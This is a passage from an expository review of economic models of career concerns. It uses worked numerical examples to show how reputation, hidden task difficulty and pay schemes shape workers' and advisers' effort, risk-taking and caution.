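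If the market expects him to shirk, it thinks that high- and low-ability workers succeed equally often, so the result does not affect his reputation. Only a bonus of £100,000 will then make him work. If the market expects effort, his reputation will be 67 per cent after a success and 25 per cent after a failure. That difference is worth about £41,700 to him, so a bonus of £58,300 is enough.

Suppose the employer offers £70,000. If the market expects the worker to try, he stands to gain about £111,700 from success, so he tries. If the market expects him to shirk, he stands to gain only £70,000, so he shirks. Either expectation proves correct, and the contract doesn't determine which one the market will hold.

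Gan and Li give an exact condition for this problem. Let *D*(*q*) be the value of the reputation at stake when the market expects the worker to make the effort with probability *q*. An employer who hopes for the best will cut the bonus to £100,000 − *D*(1), which is just enough if the market expects effort. This exposes the employer to another outcome, in which the worker sometimes or always shirks, exactly when

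***D*(1) > the lowest value of *D*(*q*)**.

In the example, *D* rises steadily from zero to £41,700, so the condition holds. More generally, it holds when effort makes the result more informative about the kind of ability that employers pay for. Suppose ability makes no difference without effort, and pay rises in proportion to reputation. The condition then holds exactly when the workers whose effort achieves most are the ones the market values most. Gan and Li think this is likely in practice because many studies find that high-skill workers tend to end up in high-wage jobs.

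The employer could rule out shirking by offering everyone a bonus of slightly more than £100,000 for success. Gan and Li show that varying the bonuses costs less. Suppose a firm hires a group of similar workers, offers 60 per cent of them just over £100,000 for success and offers the rest just over £75,000. Those with the larger bonus will work however much effort the market expects. The market knows the firm's pay policy, though not who got which bonus, so it must expect at least 60 per cent to work. At that level of expected effort, a worker's reputation is worth £25,000, which is enough to make the others work as well. The average bonus is about £90,000.

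The firm can repeat the argument with finer and finer steps. In the cheapest policy, bonuses cover the whole range from £58,300 to £100,000 and average about £78,000. Outsiders don't readily excuse a failure, because they know that many workers have strong reasons to try hard. Workers with small bonuses therefore try hard too.

The method works only if each worker's bonus is private. If future employers could see it, they would judge each worker by his own incentives, and the firm would have to pay everyone £100,000. Gan and Li note that 22 American states restrict employers from asking about past pay, which makes this secrecy plausible. They also suggest that their mechanism helps explain why workers with the same qualifications earn different amounts. That is much less certain, because bargaining and luck produce these differences too, and the wage studies they cite were not designed to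 tell these explanations apart.

Gan and Li credit *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, a paper on government agencies by Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, with the first example in which any of several market expectations could confirm itself. The example involves no bonuses, but depends on effort and ability reinforcing each other, so an agent whom the market expects to work hard loses more by failing and has more reason to work. Holmstrom's model avoids the problem because effort and ability are simply added together in a graded result, so the stakes are the same whatever the market expects.

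### When effort makes up for ability

In some jobs, effort helps less able workers more than able ones. Bar-Isaac and Ganuza (2008), in *Recruitment, training and career concerns*, call such work routine and give translation and car repair as examples. An able mechanic already knows how to fix most faults, while a less able one has to look more of them up. In creative work, such as writing a doctoral thesis, effort achieves little without some ability.

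Suppose that able mechanics know how to do 80 per cent of repairs and less able ones 40 per cent. A familiar repair succeeds 90 per cent of the time. An unfamiliar one succeeds 30 per cent of the time if the mechanic guesses and 70 per cent if he studies the manual. If nobody studies the manual, able mechanics succeed 78 per cent of the time and less able ones 54 per cent. A mechanic initially thought equally likely to be able or less able then has a reputation, measured as the estimated chance that he is able, that is 27 percentage points higher after a success than after a failure. If everybody studies the manual for unfamiliar repairs, the success rates are 86 and 78 per cent, and the difference in reputation falls to 14 points.

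In that case, mechanics have less reason to make an effort when customers expect it. If customers expect mechanics to guess, they learn a lot about a mechanic's ability from the result of a repair, which gives mechanics a reason to open the manual. If customers expect diligence, they learn less from the result, and that reason weakens. Bar-Isaac and Ganuza prove that only one level of effort is consistent with what employers expect.

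They find the same for creative work, where higher expected effort does raise the stakes. In their model each extra bit of effort is harder than the last, and the stakes never rise fast enough to support a second level of effort. So even when effort and ability are complementary, there may be only one self-confirming expectation. The danger is greater in Gan and Li's setting because the employer saves money by cutting the bonus until the worker is only just willing to try, and then a small loss of confidence in him is enough to make him stop trying.

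Training courses that bring the weakest staff up to standard make everyone's results more alike, so a result reveals less about their ability and staff have less reason to try to impress. Courses that mostly help the best staff have the opposite effect, even if both types raise average ability by the same amount.

*Career concerns with exponential learning* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2017) studies jobs in which everyone is waiting for one breakthrough, such as a scientist's first major discovery. In one variant, effort can replace ability. Breakthroughs arrive at a rate *u* that depends on effort, plus an extra rate *λ* if the agent has high ability. The chance of no breakthrough after *T* years is e^(−(*u* + *λ*)*T*) for high ability and e^(−*uT*) for low ability. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of e^(−*λT*), which does not depend on effort. If *λ* is 0.5 a year, two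 years without a breakthrough lower a reputation from 50 to 27 per cent, however hard the agent has worked.

An early breakthrough has a likelihood ratio of (*u* + *λ*)/*u*, which does depend on effort. It raises the reputation to 67 per cent if *u* is 0.5 but only to 56 per cent if *u* is 2, because someone who works that hard might well have succeeded without much talent. The reverse holds in Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, where effort changes the meaning of failure but not of success.

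In Bonatti and Hörner's main model, by contrast, only a high-ability agent can break through, and effort speeds up the breakthrough. A long wait therefore hurts an agent's reputation more if the market believes she has worked hard. There is still only one equilibrium, because the more effort employers expect from her later, the less reason she has to work hard now. If they expect her to work hard next year, they will pay her well then even if she still has no breakthrough. Her effort first rises and then falls as everyone loses hope of a breakthrough. She works too little throughout her career, and the effort she does make comes too late.

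If extra effort becomes harder quickly enough as people work more, the wage of someone still waiting for a breakthrough also rises and then falls. Bonatti and Hörner compare this pattern with records of managers at an American service firm between 1969 and 1988. Among junior managers who went eight years without promotion, real wages rose at first and then declined. The records do not show how hard the managers worked, and Bonatti and Hörner acknowledge that the same pattern could arise if people gain skill early on while their employer slowly loses confidence in them.

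## When the difficulty of the task is hidden

Most of the models so far assume that the observer knows how hard the task was. A board often doesn't. Suppose that able agents succeed at 90 per cent of easy tasks and 50 per cent of hard ones, while less able agents succeed at 60 and 20 per cent. An observer who starts from even odds then sees a failure:

| What the observer knows about the task | Able agents fail | Less able agents fail | Reputation after a failure |
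|---|---|---|---|
| It was easy | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| It was hard | 50% | 80% | 38% |
| It was equally likely to be either | 30% | 60% | 33% |

When the observer can't tell whether the task was hard, the answer is 33 per cent, closer to 38 than to 20, because the failure is evidence about the task as well as the agent. If half of all tasks are hard, 65 of every 90 failures are on hard tasks, so the probability that this task was hard rises from 50 to 72 per cent. An observer who took a simple average of 20 and 38 would get 29 per cent and judge the agent too harshly.

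### Able agents on hard tasks

This calculation assumes that both kinds of agent are equally likely to face a hard task. Suppose instead that able agents always get the hard tasks and less able agents always get the easy ones. The observer knows that tasks are assigned this way, but not which kind of task this agent had. Able agents now fail 50 per cent of the time and less able agents 40 per cent, so a failure raises an agent's reputation from 50 to 56 per cent and a success lowers it to 45. Ability still helps on every task, but able agents fail more often because only they get the hard ones.

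| Hard tasks as a share of able agents' work | Hard tasks as a share of less able agents' work | Able agents fail | Less able agents fail | Reputation after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 60% | 33% |
| 70% | 30% | 38% | 52% | 42% |
| 90% | 10% | 46% | 44% | 51% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 40% | 56% |

The 90 to 10 split is an example of Simpson's paradox. Able agents do better on both easy and hard tasks, yet they fail more often overall.

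Able agents fail more often overall only if a much larger share of their tasks is hard. On the same task, low ability adds 30 percentage points to the failure rate, and a hard task adds 40 points for either kind of agent. The share of hard tasks must therefore be more than 30/40, or 75 percentage points, higher for able agents than for less able ones. If hard tasks added less than 30 points, able agents would fail less often overall however the tasks were assigned. Smaller differences in the share of hard tasks are probably more common, and they can still make a failure nearly worthless as evidence of low ability.

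An observer should suspect a reversal when somebody who knows more about the agents' ability than the observer does decides who gets which task. Clients may bring their most desperate cases to the best lawyers, and the best surgeons may take the sickest patients. One warning sign is that the people with the worst records are also the most senior or the most in demand. A board that assigns the work itself has less reason to suspect a reversal. If it gave the adviser a hard project because it thought well of her, its starting odds already include that opinion, and a failure can only lower them.

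Where there is sorting, the difficulty of a task is evidence of the agent's ability as well as a possible excuse for failure. With the 90 to 10 split, an agent who failed at a hard task has a reputation of 85 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for one who failed at an easy task. The first agent's reputation is high mainly because she was given a hard task.

Employers may also keep some people away from tasks that would show their ability. In *Rewarding Idleness*, Canidio and Gall (2018) model young workers who want complex, visible projects because a success would raise their market value. In bad conditions, these projects lose money for the employer. Workers with fairly good prospects get visible projects in all conditions because they can accept lower pay. Workers with weaker prospects, whom Canidio and Gall call "hidden gems", get them only when the projects are profitable. A record with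 few visible projects may therefore reflect the employer's finances more than the worker's talent.

### Choosing how hard a task to attempt

People who can choose their own tasks may sort themselves into easier and harder ones. *The Hidden Perils of Career Concerns in R&D Organizations* (Siemsen, 2008) models this choice. An engineer, for example, might choose between a plain design that will probably work and an elegant one that may not. He knows his own ability and cares only about his reputation. The employer sees how difficult his design was and whether it worked, but not what else he could have chosen.

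The engineer succeeds if his ability, minus the difficulty, plus luck, comes to more than zero. If luck is symmetric around zero and *F* is its cumulative distribution, then

**chance of success = 1 − *F*(difficulty − ability)**.

With one common choice of *F*, the logistic, this is the Rasch model. Suppose that ability is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The last two columns of this table give the reputation that each kind of engineer can expect on average, before he knows whether he will succeed:

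| Difficulty | Able engineer succeeds | Less able engineer succeeds | Reputation after success | Reputation after failure | Able engineer's average | Less able engineer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | 95% | 73% | 57% | 15% | 55% | 45% |
| 0 (moderate) | 73% | 27% | 73% | 27% | 61% | 39% |
| 2 (hard) | 27% | 5% | 85% | 43% | 55% | 45% |
| 4 (very hard) | 5% | 1% | 88% | 49% | 51% | 49% |

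The most revealing difficulty is midway between the two abilities, which here is 0. An able engineer wants a design as close to that difficulty as possible, even though he would succeed more often with an easy one. A less able engineer wants a design as far from it as possible. A very hard design suits him because nearly everybody fails at it, so his failure is only weak evidence of low ability. An easy design with a difficulty of −4 would hide his lack of ability equally well, so he prefers very hard work only when the easy option isn't easy enough.

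The two kinds of engineer always rank a pair of designs in opposite order, because their average reputations must add up to 100 per cent and a design that raises one's average must lower the other's. The employer can lose from either kind's choice. An able engineer who moves from the easy design to the moderate one cuts his chance of success by 22 percentage points, and a less able one who moves from the easy design to the very hard one loses nearly all of his chance.

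Even if mostly weak engineers attempt the very hard designs, the employer can count an attempt against an engineer only if she has some idea of the alternatives, as Katok and Siemsen explain, who later tested the model in the laboratory. If she has none, a difficulty of 4 could equally well have been the harder or the easier of two options, so she learns nothing about the engineer from the choice. The assumption that she has no idea is extreme, since a manager who has supervised similar projects for years will usually know roughly what else was possible. Katok and Siemsen think she is less likely to know this when a project is radically new.

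When the employer can see the options, a less able engineer has to copy the able ones, because any other choice would give him away. Copying them can raise or lower his chance of success. If the options are easy and very hard, he now picks the easy design, and his chance rises from about 1 to 73 per cent. If they are easy and moderate, he now picks the moderate design, and his chance falls from 73 to 27 per cent. In both cases the employer learns more about her staff, because everyone now takes on the more revealing of the two tasks.

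She can also pay a bonus for success. If each percentage point of reputation is worth £1,000 to an engineer, a bonus of a little over £5,000 is enough to get a less able engineer to switch from the very hard design to the easy one. Getting an able engineer to switch from the moderate design to the easy one takes about £27,000, because he gives up more reputation for a smaller gain in his chance of success.

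All this depends on agents knowing their own ability better than the observer does. *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking* argues that this is likely among the self-employed, whom nobody monitors closely, and among experienced people, who have seen more of their own results than the market has. It is less plausible for someone in her first job.

### How one result changes the next task

The order of the successes and failures in a record matters if an early result makes the next task easier or harder, but not if every project has the same chance of success. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) gives the example of two venture capital managers. Robin's first investments did well, so promising start-ups came to her, and she did well again. Grace's first investments failed, so she had a weaker pool to choose from, but she then succeeded. After six years their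 funds have the same value, and an employer has to decide which manager to hire.

The answer depends on how success and failure change the chances of each kind of manager. The table shows three of the cases from Denrell and colleagues, all starting from even odds. Each pair of success rates lists the able agents' rate first.

| | Failure holds back mainly the less able | Only the able make much of success | The first result is revealing |
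|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates on the first task | 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% | 70% and 30% |
| Success rates after a success | 70% and 59.5% | 90% and 50% | 80% and 40% |
| Success rates after a failure | 50% and 5% | 15% and 5% | 15% and 10% |
| **Reputation after two successes** | 64% | 73% | 82% |
| **Reputation after failure, then success** | 87% | 67% | 39% |
| **Reputation after success, then failure** | 53% | 23% | 44% |
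| **Reputation after two failures** | 26% | 37% | 29% |

When failure holds back mainly the less able, Grace is the better choice. Her early failure multiplies the odds that she has high ability by 40/60, but her later success multiplies them by 50/5, bringing them to 6.7. Robin's first success multiplies her odds by 60/40. Her second raises them only to 1.8, because with so many good start-ups on offer, a weak manager would probably have succeeded too.

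When only able agents benefit much from an earlier success, the worst record is a success followed by a failure. Such an agent failed despite the advantage of having succeeded before, whereas almost anybody would fail again after a first failure. When the first result is strong evidence of ability and failure hurts everyone's later chances, a failure followed by a success is less impressive than a success followed by a failure, because the later success is only weak evidence of ability and can't make up for the first failure.

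Grace's case works only if resources and ability are what Denrell and colleagues call substitutes, so that money, contacts or coaching can make up for a lack of talent. The early result must also change the later chances a lot. If success brings new resources but failure takes none away, a comeback can never outrank two successes. Nor can it if ability and resources add up in the log-odds of success, as ability and difficulty do in the Rasch model. Success with fewer resources is then better evidence of ability, but the difference is never enough to cancel the first failure.

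Denrell and colleagues looked for the pattern among Canadian players in the National Hockey League, 92.5 per cent of whom had played in Canada's junior league. The few who had not earned 11 per cent more on average and scored more points. This fits the idea that a player who misses out on the junior league's coaching has to be very good to reach the National Hockey League. But being passed over may also have made these players train harder, and the data include only players who carried on.

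Songs can't improve by training harder, so Denrell and colleagues also used a music download experiment by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues. Eight separate groups of about 700 people each chose among 48 songs, which the website listed in order of popularity so far. Another group chose without seeing what anyone else had downloaded, and the songs' popularity in that group served as the measure of quality. Among songs that ended up equally popular, those that started slowly were of higher quality.

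The experiment gives much weaker support to the bolder claim that a slow starter can be better than a bigger hit. Denrell and colleagues estimate that a song that began with no downloads and ended with 1.2 per cent of the total is only negligibly better than one that began with 6.7 per cent and ended with 2.4. The best songs usually finished with the most downloads. Denrell and colleagues accept that counting successes seldom misleads, because few agents who fail early go on to succeed.

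### What a warning or a test reveals

Sometimes one person knows, or claims to know, how hard a task is. An adviser who warns of difficulty can gain from a failure. In *Reputation without a Control Group*, a project that uses the standard method fails exactly when her warning was right. If able advisers' warnings are right 80 per cent of the time and less able advisers' 50 per cent, a failure raises the probability that she is able from 50 to 62 per cent, and a success lowers it to 29. Counting the failure against her because she advised the project would therefore be a mistake.

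Izgarshev and Lukyanov (2025), in *Diagnostic Feedback under Hidden Task Difficulty*, study an evaluator who knows how difficult a task is but can't credibly tell the agent. Before the agent starts work, the evaluator can pay for a test that shows both of them whether the agent's ability is high or low. By deciding to test, the evaluator also reveals the difficulty. The agent sees whether there is a test and then decides whether to make an effort.

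In their main example, 90 per cent of agents have high ability and 20 per cent of tasks are difficult. Effort helps most when an agent's ability is close to what the task requires, so it adds 80 percentage points to the chance of success for a low-ability agent on an easy task or a high-ability agent on a difficult one, and only 20 points otherwise. Agents think effort is worthwhile if it adds more than 50 points, and the evaluator thinks the test is worthwhile if it adds more than 40.

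An agent who knows nothing about the task or her own ability expects effort to add about 36 points, so she doesn't try. If she knew the task was difficult, she would expect effort to add 74 points and would try. But the evaluator can't convince her just by saying the task is difficult. Even on an easy task, effort would add 26 points on average, and the evaluator wouldn't have to make that effort, so an evaluator with an easy task would also call it difficult.

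The test solves this problem because it is expensive, at 40 points. On a difficult task, the evaluator can expect the 90 per cent of agents with high ability to work if the result is good. Their work adds 0.9 × 80 = 72 points on average, which leaves her 32 points ahead after paying for the test. On an easy task, buying the test would add only 0.9 × 20 = 18 points and leave her 22 points behind. Only evaluators with difficult tasks therefore buy the test, so agents who see an evaluator buy it can tell that the task is difficult.

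If everyone could see the difficulty, nobody would buy the test. On a difficult task, untested agents would all work, which is worth 74 points to the evaluator and costs her nothing. A test would only discourage the agents it showed to have low ability. On an easy task, the test would motivate only the one agent in ten with low ability. Hiding the difficulty therefore leads the evaluator to learn more about the agent.

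A good test result motivates agents here because they know from the test that the task is difficult. If they knew the task was easy, a good result would reduce their motivation, since an able agent would expect to succeed without trying.

In another possible outcome, nobody tests because agents would take an unexpected test as a sign of an easy task. Izgarshev and Lukyanov rule this out, arguing that such a belief makes little sense. On an easy task, even full effort from every agent would add only 26 points, less than the test costs. Their result also requires high ability to be common, difficult tasks to be rare and the cost of the test to fall within a certain range. Testing everyone as a matter of policy reveals nothing about the task.

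### Comparison with others on the same task

An observer who has no test or warning to go on can look at how other people did on the same task. If an able agent and a less able one both attempt it and only one succeeds, the success rates from the start of this section imply that the able agent is the one who succeeded six times in seven when the task is easy and four times in five when it is hard. The observer therefore has good evidence of who is more able without knowing whether the task was easy or hard. In the Rasch model, the difficulty cancels exactly, and the odds that the more able agent was the one who succeeded depend only on the difference in ability.

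Comparison can't remove the effects of one person's luck or effort, or of any difficulty that the others did not share. Even if a hundred colleagues attempted the same task, the observer would learn only whether it was easy or hard. An agent who failed would then have a reputation of 20 per cent if the task was easy or 38 per cent if it was hard, instead of 33 per cent. If able agents get all the hard tasks, there is nobody less able on the same task to compare them with.

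Colleagues may also have similar abilities, because one employer selected and trained them. Suppose an agent has failed at a task of unknown difficulty, and the observer hears how one colleague did on it. The effect on her reputation, which would otherwise be 33 per cent, depends on how closely their abilities are related:

| Colleague's result | Colleague's ability is unrelated to hers | Colleague has the same ability |
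|---|---|---|
| Success | 30% | 46% |
| Failure | 36% | 25% |

Suppose a worker and her colleague both fail at the same task. If their abilities are unrelated, the colleague's failure is an excuse for hers, because it suggests that the task was hard. But if they have the same ability, the colleague's failure is further evidence against her.

Yildirim (2026), in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, traces the use of comparison to Holmstrom, who showed in 1982 that colleagues' results are useful in pay contracts to the extent that they filter out shared shocks. Meyer and Vickers (1997), in *Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives*, found that when people work for their reputations, comparison can either strengthen or weaken their incentives. Yildirim explains that comparison strengthens incentives when colleagues mainly share luck and weakens them when colleagues mainly share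 talent. An agent whose reputation depends partly on her colleagues' results has less to gain from her own effort.

Yildirim writes that Adobe, Microsoft and General Electric had moved away from ranking staff against each other by the mid-2010s, partly to avoid penalising good people in strong teams. Google, Meta and Amazon, however, have relied more on such rankings since 2022.

An employer who controls the task can also make a comparison more informative by making it unfair. In *Learning from Coarse Information*, Meyer (1991) considers an organisation that sees only which of two workers wins each contest and must then promote one of them. She shows that the last contest should favour the worker who is ahead. Suppose the odds are 2 to 1 that the leader is the better worker, and that the better worker wins a fair contest 65 per cent of the time. If the leader lost a fair last contest, the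 odds would fall to 1.08 to 1, still in her favour, so the firm would promote her whatever the result.

Now suppose the firm gives her an easier assignment, which raises her chance of winning to 84 per cent if she is better and 59 per cent if she is not. If she loses, the odds that she is better fall to 0.78 and the firm promotes her rival. The firm now makes the right choice 70 per cent of the time, up from 67.

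When there is no colleague to compare with, moving the agent between settings can help. *Ego excuses and perseverance*, a model of overconfidence, finds that someone who stays in one place can go on blaming it for her poor results, but someone whose surroundings change every period eventually learns her own true ability.

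## How fear of a visible failure changes the choice of projects

If an adviser recommends a purchase and it fails, the failure goes on her record. If she drops a purchase that would have made £30 million, nobody finds out. Both mistakes cost the company money, but only the first can damage her reputation.

Holmstrom gave an example in 1982 in which fear of a visible failure makes a manager avoid good investments. Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa built the first formal model of the problem in *Managerial Incentives and Capital Management* (1986). They showed that managers and owners can want different amounts of risk purely because the managers care about their careers, even if nobody minds working hard.

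### Why advisers hold back good projects

Lukyanov and colleagues model an adviser who studies the evidence on a project and forms a private estimate of its chance of success, which they call her confidence. Nobody, including the adviser, knows her ability. In their numerical example, half of all projects are good, and her confidence is equally likely to be anything from 25 to 75 per cent.

Suppose the company in the example gains £1 million from a success and loses £1 million from a failure, so it wants every project with a chance of success above 50 per cent. The adviser gains £40,000 from a success and loses £40,000 from a failure, so she wants the same projects. But she also cares about her reputation, which starts at 50 per cent and is worth £1,000 to her per percentage point.

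If she recommends everything above 50 per cent, her recommended projects succeed 62.5 per cent of the time on average. A success then raises her reputation to 56 per cent and a failure lowers it to 40. Now suppose that her confidence in one project is exactly 50 per cent. If she recommends it, she can expect a reputation of

0.5 × 56 + 0.5 × 40 = 48 per cent.

If she says nothing, her reputation stays at 50. Recommending the project therefore lowers her expected reputation by two points, a loss of £2,000. The public doesn't know how confident she was, so it judges the result as if she had the average confidence of 62.5 per cent, at which her expected reputation would be 50. An adviser who is less confident than that expects her reputation to fall if she recommends the project.

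Every point of reputation is worth the same to her, so she is not averse to risk, unlike the experts who fell silent when their clients' effort became easier. She raises her threshold to a confidence of 52.5 per cent, the point at which her personal stake makes up for the lost reputation. She now recommends 450 of every 1,000 possible projects instead of 500, and the 50 she drops would have earned the company about £1.26 million in total.

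This argument depends on the private estimate. In *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022), an expert can recommend an action outright or only under a stated condition, such as a particular symptom. Stating the condition lets people test the expert's competence. But the expert has no private estimate of how likely the test is to go well, so the possible gain and loss of reputation cancel out on average. The expert avoids the test only if losing reputation hurts more than gaining it helps.

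### Paying after a failure

The obvious remedy is a bonus for success, but Lukyanov and colleagues prove that it is cheaper to pay the adviser when a project she recommended fails. If the company wants her to recommend projects from a confidence of *c* upwards, the cheapest payment is

**payment after a failure = *D* / (1 − *c*)**.

Here *D* is how much better off she would be staying silent about a project at exactly that threshold, counting both her reputation and her personal stake. Her chance of failing there is 1 − *c*, so a payment of *D*/(1 − *c*) if she fails is worth *D* to her on average, which exactly offsets the advantage of staying silent.

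Suppose the company chooses a threshold of 50.8 per cent, which turns out to be the best one in the example. Recommending a project at that threshold costs her about £2,006 in reputation, and her personal stake gives back £615, so *D* is £1,391. Dividing by her 49.2 per cent chance of failure gives a payment of £2,826. A success bonus would need to be 1,391/0.508, or £2,741. The bonus is slightly smaller, but the company would have to pay it far more often:

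| Per 1,000 possible projects | Payment | Times paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid after a failure | £2,826 | 180 | £508,000 |
| Paid after a success | £2,741 | 305 | £835,000 |

The failure payment costs 39 per cent less than the success bonus. Most success bonuses would go to projects that the adviser was confident in and would have recommended anyway. Projects near the threshold fail more often, so more of the failure money goes to the recommendations the company is trying to encourage.

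The payment should not encourage bad advice, because a failure still costs her about £47,600. She loses £40,000 of her own money and about ten points of reputation, and the payment makes up for only part of the damage to her career. It need not be cash. Lukyanov and colleagues suggest guaranteed severance, a protected period before the next evaluation, or a promise not to take away responsibilities because an approved project failed.

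The company should not try to remove all the caution:

| Adviser's threshold | Projects recommended per 1,000 | Profit lost through caution | Failure payments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% (no payments) | 450 | £1,260,000 | £0 | £1,260,000 |
| 50.8% | 485 | £118,000 | £508,000 | £626,000 |
| 50% (no excess caution) | 500 | £0 | £750,000 | £750,000 |

Moving from the second row to the third adds £242,000 in payments and recovers only £118,000 of profit. Lukyanov and colleagues prove that full correction is never worthwhile in their model. A project just above the 50 per cent threshold is worth almost nothing to the company, but the company must pay more after every failure to get the adviser to recommend it.

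If the company can pay only a limited amount after a failure, for example because the staff would object, it should pay up to the limit and then add a success bonus. If a company forbids payments after a failure, bonuses may cost too much to be worth offering, so its advisers may be cautious even if it is otherwise well run.

The savings depend on the adviser's basic salary being fixed. If the company can cut her salary to recover what it pays after failures or successes, the two schemes may cost the same. The model also leaves out effort the company can't observe, so a company that also needs her to work hard would have to check that protecting her from failure doesn't make her careless.

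Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa also proposed a kind of insurance, but theirs makes the manager want to invest too much. In their model, the best wage works like a financial option, so she benefits if her market value rises and is protected if it falls. The owners then often have to ration her capital.

An internal review can replace some of the payment. Suppose a reviewer catches and vetoes 4 per cent of the bad projects the adviser recommends. This spares her the personal loss on those projects, so a smaller payment is enough to encourage her. If outsiders learn of a veto, it harms her reputation as much as a failure would, since both show that she recommended a bad project. If the review is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether a project was vetoed or she proposed nothing. At the 50.8 per cent threshold, the payment she needs after a failure or a veto falls from £2,826 to about £1,230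 with a public review and £520 with a confidential one.

This advantage disappears quickly as review gets stronger. The adviser needs no payment once a confidential reviewer catches about 5 per cent of bad projects, or a public one about 7 per cent. If the reviewer catches more, the adviser becomes too bold, and the company would have to pay her for staying silent to keep her to the same threshold. Confidentiality can then make the problem worse. Most companies would presumably want a reviewer who catches more than 5 per cent of bad projects, so this is a weak argument for confidentiality.

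### When agents take too much risk

Silence protects the adviser only because the public learns nothing about her ability from it. In the example, able and less able advisers are equally likely to stay silent, and no adviser knows which kind she is. Chen (2015) shows in *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking* that agents who know their own ability take too much risk instead of too little.

Suppose a manager can stay in an established market or enter a new one. An able manager has a 60 per cent chance of success in the new market three times in four, and a 20 per cent chance otherwise. A less able manager has the 60 per cent chance one time in four, and the 20 per cent chance otherwise. Each manager knows her own ability and has studied the market, so she knows which chance she has.

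If managers enter only when their chance of success is 60 per cent, three-quarters of the able ones enter and a quarter of the others do. Entering raises a manager's reputation from 50 to 75 per cent, and staying out lowers it to 25. Everyone who enters has the same chance of success, so the result adds no information about ability, and a manager who fails still has a reputation of 75 per cent. A manager with a 20 per cent chance can gain 50 points by entering rather than staying out, which may be worth more to her than the money she expects the company to lose.

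Chen proves that, in general, an agent who takes the risk and fails has a better reputation than one who played safe if the share of able agents rises with the chance of success. Agents of every ability then take too many risks, even if they dislike uncertainty about their reputation.

The result therefore reverses if the agent knows more about her ability than the market does. Lukyanov and colleagues acknowledge that this could reverse their result too. A newcomer is unlikely to have such knowledge, so excessive caution seems more plausible early in a career and excessive risk-taking later.

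The two problems also need different remedies. Chen finds that an agent who doesn't know her ability proves how good a project is if she can, and makes the right choice. An agent who knows her ability takes too much risk even when she can prove the project's quality.

In the model in *Too Good To Be True?* (Espinosa and Ray, 2022), only less able politicians gamble. A politician knows whether he is competent, and his competence determines how well his policies turn out on average. He secretly chooses how much the results vary around that average. Voters see the result and decide whether to keep him.

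For example, suppose that a competent leader's policies raise national income by 3 per cent on average and an incompetent leader's by nothing. The steadiest policies have a standard deviation of one percentage point. Voters think that the leader and any replacement are each equally likely to be competent or not. With these numbers, the model has the competent leader choosing the steadiest policies and the incompetent one raising his standard deviation to about 3.1 points. Voters re-elect a leader whose result is between 1.4 and 5.3 per cent:

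| Rise in national income | Probability that the leader is competent | Voters' decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | Replace |
| 3% | 83% | Re-elect |
| 6% | 18% | Replace |

A 6 per cent rise counts against the leader because a competent leader takes few risks and would almost never achieve it. Gambling still raises an incompetent leader's chance of re-election from 8 to 28 per cent, even though voters know that incompetent leaders gamble. A voter who knew only that the policy had succeeded could not tell a 6 per cent rise from a 3 per cent rise, which counts in the leader's favour.

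This pattern depends on voters not seeing all of the risk. If they could see it, an incompetent leader would have to copy the competent one's policies, and voters would re-elect anyone whose results were above a single threshold. Espinosa and Ray offer only suggestive evidence for their result. They report that the head of a Swedish fund company said it dropped managers whose returns were too high as well as those whose returns were too low. But they acknowledge that investors as a whole move money towards the funds with the best recent returns, which is the opposite of the best strategy in the model.

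### When a good reputation makes an expert cautious

It is tempting to think that respected experts must be the most cautious because they have the most to lose. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, work out when this is true. Their expert cares only about her reputation and any bonus for success, and keeps her current reputation if she recommends the safe option. If reputation is worth the same per point at every level, she recommends the risky option when her confidence is at least

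**loss after failure / (gain after success + loss after failure + bonus)**.

Suppose the public expects risky projects to succeed 80 per cent of the time for able experts and 50 per cent for less able ones, and there is no bonus:

| Current reputation | After a success | After a failure | Confidence she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 29% | 65% |
| 90% | 94% | 78% | 77% |

The more respected expert loses fewer points by failing, about 12 against 21, but she also has much less to gain, so she needs to be more confident before she takes a risk. In both rows, the confidence the expert needs equals the success rate the public expects of her, which is higher for a respected expert. If a point is worth £1,000, a success bonus of £5,000 would lower the confidence the more respected expert needs from 77 to 58 per cent.

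The table holds the 80 and 50 per cent rates fixed. In the full model, these rates depend on which projects experts choose to recommend. Lukyanov and Vlasova therefore have to assume that the loss from failure grows relative to the gain from success as reputation rises. They also give examples in which this assumption fails and respected experts can become bolder.

Lukyanov and Vlasova also suggest that respected experts are more cautious because clients follow their advice more often, which makes their failures more visible. But in their model, how often clients follow advice does not affect the threshold. An expert's reputation changes only if the client follows the recommendation, so a client who is more likely to follow it increases the expert's possible gain and loss in the same proportion.

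They predict that senior experts will recommend risky projects less often than junior experts, and succeed more often when they do. A higher success rate alone would be poor evidence of caution, since senior experts may have better judgement.

In *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility*, Lukyanov (2025) finds no link between reputation and caution if each point of reputation is worth the same, the safe option reveals nothing about ability, and successes and failures are equally visible. The expert and the public in this model expect the same success rate, so the possible gain and loss in reputation cancel out on average, whatever the expert's current reputation.

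Lukyanov also argues that making failures more visible can make respected experts bolder, and gives the example of Registered Reports, a format in which journals accept a study before anyone knows its results. In the model, however, an expert whose failure disappears from the record gets nothing, so keeping the failure on the record helps her. That may be true of a scientist whose negative result would otherwise go unpublished, but it is not true of an adviser who would keep her reputation if nobody heard about the failure.

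### Refusing to admit a failure

A manager's fear for her reputation can lead her to take more risk once a project is under way, because stopping would reveal that it has gone wrong. Halac and Kremer (2018), in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, study a manager who learns privately whether a project is bad, while outsiders see only whether she continues with it. Their main example is a bank that keeps refinancing a borrower who cannot repay.

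With one set of their numbers, converted into pounds and years, every loan brings in £150,000 a year. A bad loan also produces losses of £1 million, on average 0.36 times a year, so continuing with it makes a net loss of £210,000 a year. The manager knows that a loan is bad as soon as the first loss occurs. If the market were certain that her loans were good, her reputation would be worth £240,000 a year to her, and a lower reputation is worth proportionately less. If she stops a loan, everyone knows that it was bad and her reputation falls to zero.

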